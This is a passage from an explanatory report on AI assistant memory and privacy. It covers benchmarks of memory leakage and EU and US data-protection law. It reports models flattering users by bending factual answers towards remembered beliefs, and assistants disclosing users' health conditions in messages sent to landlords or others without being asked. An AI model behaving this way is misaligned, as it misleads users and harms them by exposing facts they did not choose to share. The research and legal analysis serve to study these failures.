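Delay may explain some of this. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems, and the researchers didn't report a test after 30 days. The results were also unstable. Copilot's rate fell from 23.8% to 1.9% in the round with pasted text, even though the deletion procedure was the same, and with only two invented people per service it's hard to say why. Even so, someone who deletes a diagnosis and then hands the laptop to a partner or housemate can't count on the diagnosis being gone by the next day.

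### A memory in the wrong conversation

Remembered facts can spoil answers that only the user sees, like the bedtime suggestion that mentioned absent caregivers. Pulipaka and colleagues call it cross-domain leakage when a memory from one part of the user's life inappropriately influences an answer about another. Using a health fact in a recipe isn't leakage, because it is relevant there.

The PersistBench benchmark gives a model a list of 4 to 16 invented memories and a question. In 200 cases, the list includes facts from other areas of life that the answer doesn't need. A second language model scores the answer from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence, and a score of 3 or more counts as a failure. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53%. In the worst leaks, facts about education and early experiences influenced answers to questions about health.

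Another 200 cases test for flattery. In these, the memories include the user's beliefs or identity, and the question calls for a neutral, factual answer. A model fails if it bends the answer towards what the user seems to believe. The median failure rate was 97%, and questions that touched on the user's identity produced the most flattery. Someone who once mentioned a faith or a political view may therefore later get agreement they didn't ask for, without knowing that the old remark caused it.

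These percentages show that realistic cases where most models fail are easy to find. They don't measure how often memory spoils ordinary answers, because the researchers selected difficult cases. They had software generate many versions of each scenario, keep those that made three test models fail, and confirm the best ones on other models. People then checked that the cases were realistic. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on both tests, and newer models may do better.

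### Letters and emails to other people

A leak does more harm when the answer goes to someone else. The tenant can ignore an odd mention of bipolar disorder in a recipe, but can't take back one in a message the landlord has already read.

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) built *CIMemories*, a benchmark for this problem based on Nissenbaum's theory. It gives a model the stored profile of an invented user and a task that involves another party, such as applying for a loan. For each attribute, the benchmark specifies whether it belongs in that task. Income belongs in a loan application, but a miscarriage doesn't. Sharing the same attribute can be necessary in one task and a violation in another, so a model can't pass by memorizing a list of attributes to withhold. The highest violation rate was 69%.

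CIMemories checks for attributes the model states. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines what a reader could work out from the rest of the message. In one example, an assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes through a travel coordinator at work. The assistant never mentions diabetes, but it requests a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, from which the coordinator can guess the condition.

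The researchers tested ten sensitive attributes, including pregnancy, high blood pressure, two religions and financial distress, in ten routine tasks such as booking a flight or a company dinner. The assistant's memory held three records of activity that pointed to the attribute, but no direct statement such as "I have diabetes". A separate model played the recipient, read the assistant's message and made three guesses about the sender. The researchers kept only tasks that the assistant could complete without accommodating the attribute, and subtracted the guesses that were right even when the memory held no sensitive records.

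They ran the test twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to protect the user's privacy:

| Model | States the attribute, ordinary instructions | States it, privacy instructions | Recipient can guess it, ordinary instructions | Recipient can guess it, privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 26.1% | 16.2% |
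| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 61.3% | 37.4% |

With the privacy instructions, the first three models almost never named the attribute, but a recipient could still guess it in 16% to 25% of cases. A case counts as a leak if any of five replies gave the attribute away, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. A busy landlord may also be worse at guessing than a language model told to guess.

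The clues were mostly functional needs, such as less salt for high blood pressure, blackout curtains for insomnia, or pasteurised food for pregnancy. People who state a need instead of a condition choose what to reveal, but in this test the assistant made that choice for them by mentioning needs nobody had asked it to. Some users would be glad that it asked about a hotel fridge, though the benchmark's scoring doesn't allow for that. Huang and colleagues point out that the assistant could have asked whether the room had a fridge without saying what it was for.

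The boiler letter might contain a clue, such as a request that the engineer not come before noon because the tenant's medication causes drowsiness. Even without the name of an illness, the landlord would know that the tenant takes strong medication.

Facts that reveal little separately can also reveal a secret when combined. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, wrote 288 cases in which no single conversation contains the secret. In one case, a user mentions a payment date, later links the payment to a code name, and in another conversation explains that the code name refers to a repayment schedule for rent arrears. The user then asks for a message to a letting desk about a change of payment date, and an assistant that combines its notes could reveal the arrears. With six different memory systems, the model disclosed the whole secret in 5.9%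 to 13.9% of cases, even though its instructions told it not to volunteer private facts. The main test used a small model, with 9 billion parameters, so leading assistants may do better. But a rule against saving sensitive facts, like Anthropic's, would have trouble preventing these disclosures, because no note looks sensitive when the assistant saves it.

When an assistant can send messages itself, the user loses the chance to catch a mistake first. Jarin and colleagues tested this with prompts designed to draw stored facts into emails. Gemini, the only service in their audit that completed such tasks unaided, sent a stored fact to the recipient in 31.9% of attempts. The emails revealed a miscarriage, heavy drinking and a student visa. Ordinary requests would presumably lead to fewer disclosures.

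*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) showed that an observer can sometimes infer stored facts, such as health conditions, even from routine text that never mentions them. A landlord with one letter is unlikely to manage this. The finding matters more for assistants that answer large numbers of messages on a user's behalf.

### The case for remembering

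Turning memory off would prevent these leaks, but the tenant would also lose a safeguard. Suppose that a month after the headache, the tenant asks what to take for a sprained ankle. An assistant that remembers the lithium can warn against ibuprofen again. Without memory, the warning depends on the tenant realising that the lithium matters to a question about an ankle and mentioning it again.

This is the strongest argument for memory. A memory that worked properly would also have helped the user who had once had intestinal surgery, by connecting the operation with the question about muscle toning.

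Memory also spares people from explaining themselves repeatedly, which most of the disabled users in Taheri and colleagues' study valued. Anthropic gives this as its reason for letting users opt in to sensitive topics, such as a gluten allergy that Claude can take into account when planning a week's meals. Repetition also reduces privacy, since each explanation leaves another copy in the chat history.

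Remembered traits can help even in a letter to a landlord. If the building's water had been off for two days, the lithium would be relevant, because dehydration can raise lithium in the blood to a dangerous level. Saying that someone in the flat has a medical need for drinking water might get the supply restored sooner without naming the illness.

### Why "be discreet" is a blunt instruction

Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models told to keep sensitive facts private tended to share everything or nothing, rather than judging each case. The instruction that kept a diagnosis out of one message also kept necessary facts out of others.

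One likely reason is that the instruction mentions only the type of information. Whether the tenant's lithium use belongs in an answer depends on who will read it and why. It belongs in advice about a sprained ankle, it may belong in a letter about the water supply as an unnamed medical need, and it doesn't belong in a letter about the boiler. The instruction "don't reveal health information" doesn't help a model tell these cases apart. The cautious response is to leave the fact out every time, and an omission is harder to notice than a leak.

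Software that withholds memories from the model runs into the same problem. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used PersistBench to test a filter that gave the model only memories worded like the question. Leakage fell from 56.2% to 24.4%, but failures rose from 23.3% to 71.3% on the benchmark's 100 cases where the right answer depends on a memory. "Takes lithium" isn't worded much like "sprained ankle", so this kind of filter could easily drop the one memory that matters.

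Hannoon and colleagues got better results with a gentler method. They kept every memory but sorted them under headings such as health, housing and work, and let the sorting model add headings where needed. Leakage fell by 8.8 percentage points on average, and failures to use helpful memories also fell slightly, to 20.7%. Flattery barely changed. Headings help when a fact clearly belongs to one area, as the tenant's diagnosis does, but they help less with a fact such as having a grab rail in the bathroom, which concerns both health and housing.

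Privacy instructions had better results in InferPriv. With them, the five models still met the user's stated requirements in 90% to 96% of tasks, a drop of at most 2.3 points. These models are newer than those in CIMemories and may be better at telling a requirement from a secret. The requirements were also easier to recognise, because InferPriv counted only those stated explicitly in the user's memory, such as a vegetarian diet or a scheduling conflict. It didn't measure unstated links, like the one between lithium and a sprained ankle, where a cautious model is most likely to leave out something useful.

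Training can push a model towards sharing too much. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained copies of six models, most of them from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, on 3,000 examples of an office assistant at work. One set of copies learned to use any available information without asking, while the other learned to ask before using information from elsewhere, such as emails or files. Both sets of examples solved the user's task equally well, and neither contained a privacy violation.

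The copies that learned not to ask became much worse at judging what to share in unrelated situations. Their accuracy fell by an average of 70% on a test of whether an assistant should disclose something while using tools, and by 15% on CIMemories. The copies that learned to ask lost less than 1.5%. Providers have a commercial reason to train assistants not to ask, because they want assistants that do more without checking with the user. Standard safety tests wouldn't reveal the damage.

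Asking also suits the tenant's case. Before writing to the landlord about the water supply, the assistant could tell the tenant that mentioning a medical need might speed up the repair, and offer a sentence that leaves out the diagnosis. The question takes a few seconds to answer, and if the tenant dislikes the suggestion, nobody else has seen it. The assistant doesn't need to ask about the boiler, because that letter needs only the address, the fault and the date it began.

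## Does data protection law let a provider make sensitive data the price of good answers?

In the European Union, a provider's own rules about what an assistant may remember must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since 2018, the GDPR has applied to any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. It covers all "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting, reading, storing and deleting. The provider bears the duties under the law, and users can type whatever they like about themselves.

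Under this law, a provider may use a health fact to write an answer that needs it, if the user explicitly agrees. It may not withhold the answer until the user also agrees to unrelated uses of that fact, such as advertising. Most of the legal difficulty is deciding which uses are unrelated and when a user has really agreed.

### The list in Article 9

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing special categories of personal data unless one of ten exceptions applies. These categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Health includes mental illness, disability and pregnancy.

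Most of the exceptions have little to do with chatbots, since they cover matters such as employment law, court cases, public archives, and emergencies in which the person can't consent. The exception for medical care seems more relevant, but it requires someone bound by professional secrecy, and a general chatbot has nobody in that position.

Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The EU Court of Justice read it narrowly in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), holding that clicking a button on a website makes the information public only if the user has chosen beforehand, with full knowledge, to show it to an unlimited number of people. The users whose shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's results had probably not made that choice, and someone typing in a private chat certainly hasn't.

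That leaves explicit consent. For ordinary personal data, Article 6 also lets a company process what it needs to perform a contract, or to pursue its "legitimate interests" if the person's interests don't outweigh them. Article 9 contains neither option, so a provider can rely on the contract to process a shopper's shoe size but needs explicit consent to process a user's mention of their depression.

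The list of sensitive data in Article 9 of the GDPR omits many sensitive traits, including poverty, debt, homelessness, immigration status and a history of domestic abuse. Criminal convictions have a separate rule in Article 10. If a user mentions unpaid rent, only the ordinary protections apply, and the provider can process that information without asking for explicit consent. But explaining an unlisted trait can require revealing a listed one. An asylum seeker who asks for help with a statement, for example, will often have to describe the religion or politics that put them in danger.

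### One sentence about depression

Suppose a teacher in Lisbon writes, "I've been off work with depression for three months. Help me ask my head teacher if I can come back part-time." The provider could use this health information in four ways, and the law treats each separately because consent must be specific to a purpose.

The first use is writing the letter. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said in its 2020 guidelines that "explicit" consent means the person must expressly state their consent, for example by signing a form or ticking a box. The teacher has stated a fact and made a request, but she hasn't stated that the company may process her health data. One could reasonably infer from her request that she wants the assistant to read the sentence, but that is ordinary consent, and Article 9 requires more.

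On a strict reading, then, a provider breaks the law whenever a user mentions an illness to its chatbot without having agreed to a notice. The provider could avoid this by asking once, the first time health comes up, whether it may use such facts to answer. The notice would be a small nuisance, and many people would click through it without reading it.

The teacher also can't consent for anyone else. If she writes about her husband's depression, the health data are his, and he may not know about the conversation. Article 9 has no obvious exception for this common situation.

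The second use, memory, needs its own agreement, because saving "User has depression" helps with later conversations and not with the letter. If she had typed "remember that I have depression", the provider would have good evidence of that agreement. Few users make such requests, and Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT has saved health information without them. Some users may have accepted a general notice when they opened their accounts, but that is weak evidence of explicit consent to store a diagnosis.

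The third use is training future models, which doesn't help with the letter. Many services train on chats unless the user turns a setting off. Leaving that setting on isn't explicit consent, because the Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (C-673/17, 2019) that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent even for cookies. Companies can argue that training serves their legitimate interests, but that justification exists only for ordinary data. In Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024), the EDPB accepted that legitimate interests could sometimes justify training, but it didn't analyze special category data.

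Courts haven't always applied the ban strictly. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts, although the posts were bound to include some sensitive data. Using private conversations is harder for a company to defend, because the people who wrote them didn't expect an audience.

The last use is advertising. The provider would need the teacher's explicit consent to show her antidepressant ads based on what she wrote. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and bans online platforms from targeting ads by profiling people with special category data, even with their consent. But that ban covers services that spread users' content to the public, and a private chat with an assistant isn't obviously one.

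### When refusing means worse help

Under the GDPR, consent counts only if the person gives it freely. Article 7(4) requires anyone judging this to take "utmost account" of whether a provider makes its service conditional on consent to processing personal data that the service doesn't need. The recitals, which explain the law's provisions, add that people must be able to refuse or withdraw consent without detriment.

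The EDPB's guidelines show that this doesn't forbid every arrangement in which people who withhold sensitive data get worse answers. In one example, an airline offers assistance to passengers who can't travel alone and asks a customer for health information to arrange it. She can fly without the assistance, but to get it she has to say what she needs. Her consent is valid because the information is necessary for the service she requested. In another example, a company makes ski goggles to a customer's eye prescription and also sells standard ones. Customers who keep their prescription private get goggles that suit their eyes less well, and the EDPB still regards the other customers' consent as free.

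The teacher's letter works like the goggles. If she doesn't mention her depression, she gets a more general letter, and the provider has done nothing wrong. The guidelines treat a deliberate downgrade differently. A company can show that consent was free by showing that people can withdraw it without the company downgrading the service.

*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* is the leading case on this distinction. Facebook combined what people did on its own site with their activity on Instagram, WhatsApp and other companies' websites, and anyone who wanted an account had to accept this. Germany's competition authority prohibited the arrangement in 2019, and Meta went to court. The Court of Justice reached three conclusions that apply to chatbots:

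- Processing is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" to the service. Personalised content was useful to Facebook's users, but the Court doubted that a social network needed it.
- A dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but its dominance is an important reason to doubt that users chose freely.
- Users must be able to refuse each use that the contract doesn't need without giving up the whole service. The company must offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

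The provider therefore may not give the teacher a slower model or shorter answers because she refuses to let it use her data for training or advertising. Google's arrangement for Gemini looks doubtful for health data, since users who turn off "Keep Activity" to stop training also lose saved chats. Saving a chat and training on it are separate purposes, and people may want one without the other.

The answer is less clear when the teacher refuses memory. The teacher gets less help without it, but only because the assistant has less information, as with the goggles. Whether a chat without memory is "equivalent" to one with it may depend on the product. An assistant sold mainly as a long-term companion might not work without memory, so its provider could argue that memory is part of the service.

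The reference to a fee leaves room for a provider to charge people who refuse advertising. In a 2024 opinion on "consent or pay" offers, the EDPB concluded that large platforms usually can't obtain valid consent if the only choices are paying and accepting targeted ads. Meta challenged the opinion, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case because an EDPB opinion isn't legally binding (Barczentewicz 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*). Meta has appealed, so nobody yet knows how much a chatbot company could charge for an ad-free plan without undermining the consent of those who don't buy it.

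The closest case on whether a company may require customers to disclose a trait involves a French railway. SNCF Connect, which sells train tickets online, required customers to identify themselves as "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an association that campaigns against sex and gender discrimination, complained. In January 2025 the Court of Justice (C-394/23) held that the railway didn't need this information to sell a ticket or to write politely to its customers, because it could use a greeting that fits everyone. By the same principle, if a chatbot can serve people without knowing their gender, the convenience of addressing them in a certain way doesn't justify requiring it on a sign-up form.

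A company that breaks the rules on consent or special categories of data can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also has to prove that users consented, so it can't rely on a lack of complaints.

### Collecting less and deleting more

Even with valid consent, a provider can't keep everything a user tells it. Article 5 requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, a principle called data minimisation. "Adequate" means enough for the job, so the principle doesn't oblige an assistant to know as little as possible. Kempermann and colleagues showed that a few facts about income and debt can make financial advice safer.

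Which data are necessary depends on the purpose, so a provider might try to choose a very broad one, such as "improving your experience". The GDPR requires purposes to be specific, and the Court of Justice limited this tactic in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, 2024). It held that a social network may not use all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. It also held that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems's public statement about his sexual orientation didn't allow Meta to process other data about it from elsewhere.

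Data minimisation favours storing the teacher's practical needs rather than their condition. To help with timetables next month, an assistant could store "working mornings only until Easter" instead of "has depression". This note would be just as useful and less revealing, and the provider could let it expire.

Article 25 of the GDPR requires the provider to build data protection into the product and, by default, process only the data each purpose needs. This duty covers how much data the provider collects, how long it keeps them and who can see them. A memory feature that leaves out health information unless the user opts in, as Claude's now does, fits this rule much better than one that saves a diagnosis and relies on the user to notice.

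If the teacher withdraws her consent, Article 17 gives her a right to have the data erased, provided the company has no other legal ground to keep it. The company normally has a month to respond to a request, so the audit by Jarin and colleagues, in which ChatGPT's answers revealed facts 48 hours after deletion, doesn't prove a violation. But the legal right is broader than the delete buttons, which leave users to find every copy themselves. Someone who makes a formal request can ask for all data about their depression to be erased, and the company has to find it.

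Erasing a fact from a trained model is much harder. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, so the right to erasure may sometimes apply to the model itself. Retraining a large model for one person would be extremely expensive, which is one reason the EU is considering a reform.

### When a guess counts as health data

The teacher named her illness, but an assistant might infer it from remarks about sleep, appointments and sick notes. Three rulings suggest that the law would often treat such an inference like an explicit disclosure.

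In C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers data from which someone can deduce a special category trait. Lithuania had required the head of a publicly funded organisation to publish a declaration of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader could easily deduce the person's sexual orientation.

*Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024) extended this to uncertain deductions. A German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued because the pharmacist had not obtained customers' explicit consent to process their health data. The medicines didn't require a prescription, so a customer could have been buying them for a relative. The Court held that the order details were health data, even though they revealed the customer's health only with a certain degree of probability. Its adviser, the Advocate General, had thought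 the connection too loose.

In the Facebook case, the Court added that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company wanted it. If stored guesses about sexual orientation prompted any of the Grindr suggestions that Wang and colleagues recorded, those guesses were special category data, even though nearly all were wrong.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues showed how much a model can guess from a single conversation. If the mere possibility of a correct guess were enough under these rulings, nearly every chat would fall under Article 9, including the one about the castle and the bus home. A request for step-free places is weaker evidence of a disability than a mention of a screen reader, and the Court hasn't said how probable an inference must be for Article 9 to apply.

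One workable rule would treat a system's conclusions about a user as sensitive data, but not the ordinary remarks it could guess from, such as a comment about being tired. A note reading "probably depressed", or an advertising category for people with low mood, should clearly count, because it is a conclusion the system can act on. The rulings don't adopt this rule, and *Lindenapotheke* partly conflicts with it, because the order details were sensitive whether or not the pharmacist drew a conclusion from them.

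The Court's ruling in the Facebook case is even stricter for companies that train models. Under that ruling, if a company collects sensitive data together with other data and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Read literally, this could forbid training on almost any large collection of text, because some of it will always describe somebody's health, religion or sex life.

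### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. According to the Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note on GDPR* (2026), the exception would cover only companies that don't aim to process special category data but still have some in their data, and they would need appropriate safeguards. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to process personal data for AI.

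The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in February 2026 with joint opinion 2/2026. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides, they saw no need for the article on legitimate interests, but wanted clear conditions and a right to object if lawmakers kept it. They also asked lawmakers to clarify which incidental or residual sensitive data the new exception would cover.

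The Council, which represents the member states' governments, then rewrote both parts several times. The table shows how the text changed.

| Version | Special category data | Other personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Exception for data that a company processes residually without aiming to | New article on legitimate interests, with an unconditional right to object |
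| Council draft, June 2026 | Exception only for "incidental and residual" data, and not for data that people give an AI system during use | No article. A recital mentions legitimate interests |
| Council position, October 2026 | Exception for leftover data that a company didn't set out to collect | The article returns as 88 bis, with the GDPR's ordinary right to object |

The June version took shape partly because several governments opposed special rules for one technology. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026) explains that they wanted the GDPR to remain technology-neutral, and that highlighting one legal ground for AI could prejudge cases that authorities should assess individually. A vote planned for the end of June then did not take place because a group of countries led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a notice from the Czech technology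 association AAVIT.

The governments agreed on a position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), companies may not deliberately collect special category data for training. If they find some, they must delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, they must prevent the data from appearing in the system's answers or reaching third parties.

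The October text would also let a company that receives pseudonymised data treat them as not personal if it can't identify the people behind them. In such data, a code or something similar replaces the identifying details. Cornelißen adds that anyone processing data on another company's behalf would remain under the GDPR. Contractors who review chats for a provider would therefore still have to follow it. An independent buyer might not, which matters because a chat without a name can still contain enough detail to identify someone.

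### Critics and supporters

The privacy organisation noyb, which Schrems chairs, condemned the October position two days later. In *AI* (2026), it argues that companies' profits would "typically trump" people's right to privacy, since any processing in the context of AI would be assumed to serve an overriding legitimate interest. Companies could train on old chats and social media posts without anyone's consent. The new article refers to a right to object and a duty to take safeguards, but noyb points out that the GDPR already contains both.

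In Cornelißen's milder reading, the same article would settle a disputed point in the companies' favour, but they would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because the legitimate interests ground requires it. If Cornelißen is right, the practical change is smaller than noyb suggests, although a company defending itself in court would start from a much stronger position than today.

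On either reading, Article 88 bis alone would not let a provider process data about the teacher's depression, because it supplies a ground under Article 6 and health data also need an exception under Article 9. The dispute over special category data is therefore mainly about the narrower exception. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, examined an early Council draft of that exception in its *Assessment of the first draft*. It acknowledged that the draft's sequence of avoiding, removing and protecting sensitive data was stricter than the Commission's version, but objected that sensitive data could still remain inside AI systems.

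Barczentewicz, whose organisation had supported the Commission's proposal, replies that companies training on text from the web can't avoid collecting some sensitive data, and that lawmakers have to decide what follows from that. This is hard to dispute, because without an exception the law forbids something every developer of a large language model does, and leaves the authorities to choose whom to pursue. Noerr's *Digital omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, a law firm's commentary, makes a similar practical case for the article on legitimate interests, because asking everyone in a training set for consent is barely workable.

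The supporters' argument applies best to old web pages, whose authors a company can't contact. It is much weaker for chats, because a provider can ask its users' permission on screen and leave out the conversations of those who decline.

The Council's position on the reform would also make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests for copies of personal data. EDRi wants the law to state that a broad or exploratory request isn't abusive merely for being broad. Dash and colleagues relied on such requests to study ChatGPT's memory, so a broad reading of "excessive" could make this kind of research harder.

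None of this is law yet. Two parliamentary committees are handling the proposal, with Aura Salla as lead member for industry and Marina Kaljurand for civil liberties. Their joint draft report, published in late June, largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) graded each one. By its count, the centre-right European People's Party did most to weaken protection, while the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left did most to strengthen it.

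Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). It can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission only after that (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, though Germany's known complaints concern cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment more than health data.

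### Could the new exception cover memory?

If the exception becomes law, a provider might argue that a memory feature is part of "operating" an AI system and that any health facts in it are residual. That argument is weak because the provider deliberately keeps the note that the teacher has depression so that the assistant can use it later. The note is useful only because it contains the sensitive fact.

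The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the June draft, contained two passages that would settle the matter. The first excluded special category data that people provide to an AI system while using it from the proposed exception. The second excluded any processing that requires sensitive data, leaving companies to rely on the existing exceptions instead. Even if the final law drops the first passage, deliberately storing health facts in an AI system's memory can hardly count as incidental processing.

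The case is closer when a product has a rule against saving health facts but the assistant stores the teacher's diagnosis anyway. The company didn't intend this and had taken measures to prevent it, so the note resembles the leftover data that the exception describes. The company would still have to delete the note on finding it. If it knew that its filter often failed, perhaps because outside researchers had published an audit, it would find it hard to keep calling such notes incidental.

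The first June passage matters most for training on chats. Barczentewicz read a similar passage in the May draft as excluding everything users type into prompts from the exception. A company could respond that the passage covers only the live conversation, and that reusing the log for training is a separate step in development. Barczentewicz's reading fits the words better, because the data came from a user either way. Without the passage, companies could claim that health facts in millions of logs are unavoidable leftovers, even though the companies invited people to type there.

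Lawmakers have already allowed one deliberate use of sensitive data, which is detecting and correcting bias. A different part of the package, in force since July 2026, amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Barczentewicz explains that it extended an existing permission to process special category data for this purpose to more companies and systems, where strictly necessary. A provider could use the permission to check whether its assistant gives worse advice to people who mention depression, but not to remember which users mentioned it.

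### The United States

An American teacher who wrote the same sentence would have no national equivalent of Article 9. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law of 1996, binds only health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the firms that process their billing data, and contractors that handle patient information for them, though many people assume it protects medical information everywhere. A company that runs a general chatbot is not covered when a member of the public types in a symptom, but it is covered when it handles patient records for a hospital. The same diagnosis can therefore have strong protection in a hospital's chatbot and little in a general chatbot on the patient's phone.

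The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers. In 2023 it ordered BetterHelp, an online counselling service, to pay $7.8 million after alleging that the company had shared customers' health information with Facebook and other advertisers despite promising to keep it private. Because this kind of enforcement mostly holds companies to their own promises, a provider that openly reserves broad rights in its privacy policy runs less risk.

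Several states have gone further, and three of them show different approaches. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, was written to protect health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. A company needs consent to collect health data, unless it needs the data to provide something the person requested. Sharing the data requires separate consent, and selling it requires a signed authorisation. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The law also expressly covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning, whereas in the EU the courts had to settle whether inferred data was covered. Individuals can sue companies that violate the law.

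California mostly lets companies use sensitive data until someone objects. Its privacy law has a broad definition of sensitive personal information that, unlike the GDPR's, includes citizenship and immigration status. People can tell a company to use such information only for what an average customer would expect of the service. This right applies only when the company uses the information to infer characteristics about the person, so it may not cover a chat log that nobody analyses but should cover a memory feature that builds a profile.

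Since April 2026, Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act has let a company collect, process or share sensitive data only if this is "strictly necessary" to provide a specific product or service that the person requested. The act also bans selling sensitive data. Consent doesn't make other uses legal, so a company can't use information about the teacher's depression for advertising even if the teacher clicks "I agree".

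| Law | Depression | Immigration status | Debt | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Yes | No | No | In practice, explicit consent |
| Washington | Yes | No | No | Consent, or necessity for a service the person requested |
| California | Yes | Yes | No | No consent in advance, but people can limit the use |
| Maryland | Yes | Yes | No | Strict necessity for a service the person requested |

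None of the four treats debt as sensitive in itself.

California's law also bars companies from giving people worse service for using their privacy rights. But a company may offer a different price or quality if the difference is reasonably related to the value of the person's data to the business. A provider could therefore try to justify a better plan for users who share more by calculating what their data are worth. The same calculation wouldn't help the provider in the EU, where the test starts from what the service needs rather than what the data are worth.

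Maryland's rule leaves the least room for such a trade, but its effect on memory depends on what the user requested. If the teacher turns on a memory feature and tells it to keep her health in mind, storing her depression diagnosis is plausibly necessary for the service she chose. If she only wanted a letter and the assistant saved the diagnosis without being asked, the provider would have to explain why writing the letter required a permanent record of it.

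## Can an assistant answer well without knowing the trait?

Maryland's test is whether a service strictly needs the sensitive fact, and many answers don't need it. Often the answer depends only on which of a few cases applies, and users can work that out without telling the assistant. An assistant can cover every case in one answer, ask what the user needs instead of which trait they have, choose a default that suits more people, or answer first and then explain which details would change the answer.

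### Answers that cover each case

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Can I fast for 24 hours?" It replies, "Don't fast without your doctor's advice if you use insulin or take tablets such as gliclazide for diabetes, because your blood sugar could fall dangerously low. The same goes if you're pregnant, take lithium or have had an eating disorder. Most other healthy adults can do it if they keep drinking water."

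A conditional answer states what to do in each relevant case, so users can find the advice that applies to them without revealing the trait. The leaflet in a packet of ibuprofen does this by listing the people who shouldn't take the drug, and nobody has to tell the manufacturer whether they are one of them.

The exceptions come first, so a hurried reader sees them before the permission. The warning came last in the weight-loss advice for the fictional 17-year-old.

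Conditional answers work best when the cases are few. Warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, interacts with so many medicines and foods that a full list would make the relevant one hard to find. Long answers can also lose points in testing. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the medical benchmark HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for response length, presumably to discourage padding. An assistant can keep the answer short by grouping exceptions that call for the same action, as the fasting answer does with pregnancy, lithium and eating disorders.

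Models don't reliably answer well on their own when they don't know the trait. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026), 73 skin cancer patients practised dressing a wound while a researcher answered their questions through a voice assistant. Of the 160 questions that needed a reply, 67 depended on something the assistant couldn't know, such as which object the patient was holding. When one patient asked, "Is this the tape?", the assistant could still have helped by describing the tape so the patient could check.

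When the researchers put the same questions to seven language models, the models often treated unknown facts as known. Their average error rate was 68% and fell only to 55% when the researchers supplied the full procedure and a clinical handout. Newer models made fewer of these mistakes when explicitly told to avoid them, but they still made some.

### Questions about the need

Suppose someone who needs to keep insulin cold asks an assistant for a hotel in Porto. The assistant asks, "Do you need anything from the room or the building, such as a lift, a fridge or a quiet floor?" The user answers, "A fridge," and the assistant suggests three hotels with fridges in the rooms. The user never has to mention the insulin, and a parent with baby milk would have given the same answer.

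Some disabled people already tell assistants what they need without naming a condition, but they have to guess which needs matter. They wouldn't have to guess if the assistant asked about the relevant needs. Their answers would also give the model less to stereotype than "I am autistic" did in the audit by Wohn and colleagues.

American disability law has long let businesses ask what a service dog does without asking for its owner's diagnosis. A restaurant that bans pets must still admit a dog trained to help with its owner's disability. According to *Service Animals*, a US government guide, staff who can't tell whether a dog qualifies may ask whether it is a service animal required because of a disability, and what work or task it does. They may not ask about the nature of the disability or demand documents or a demonstration.

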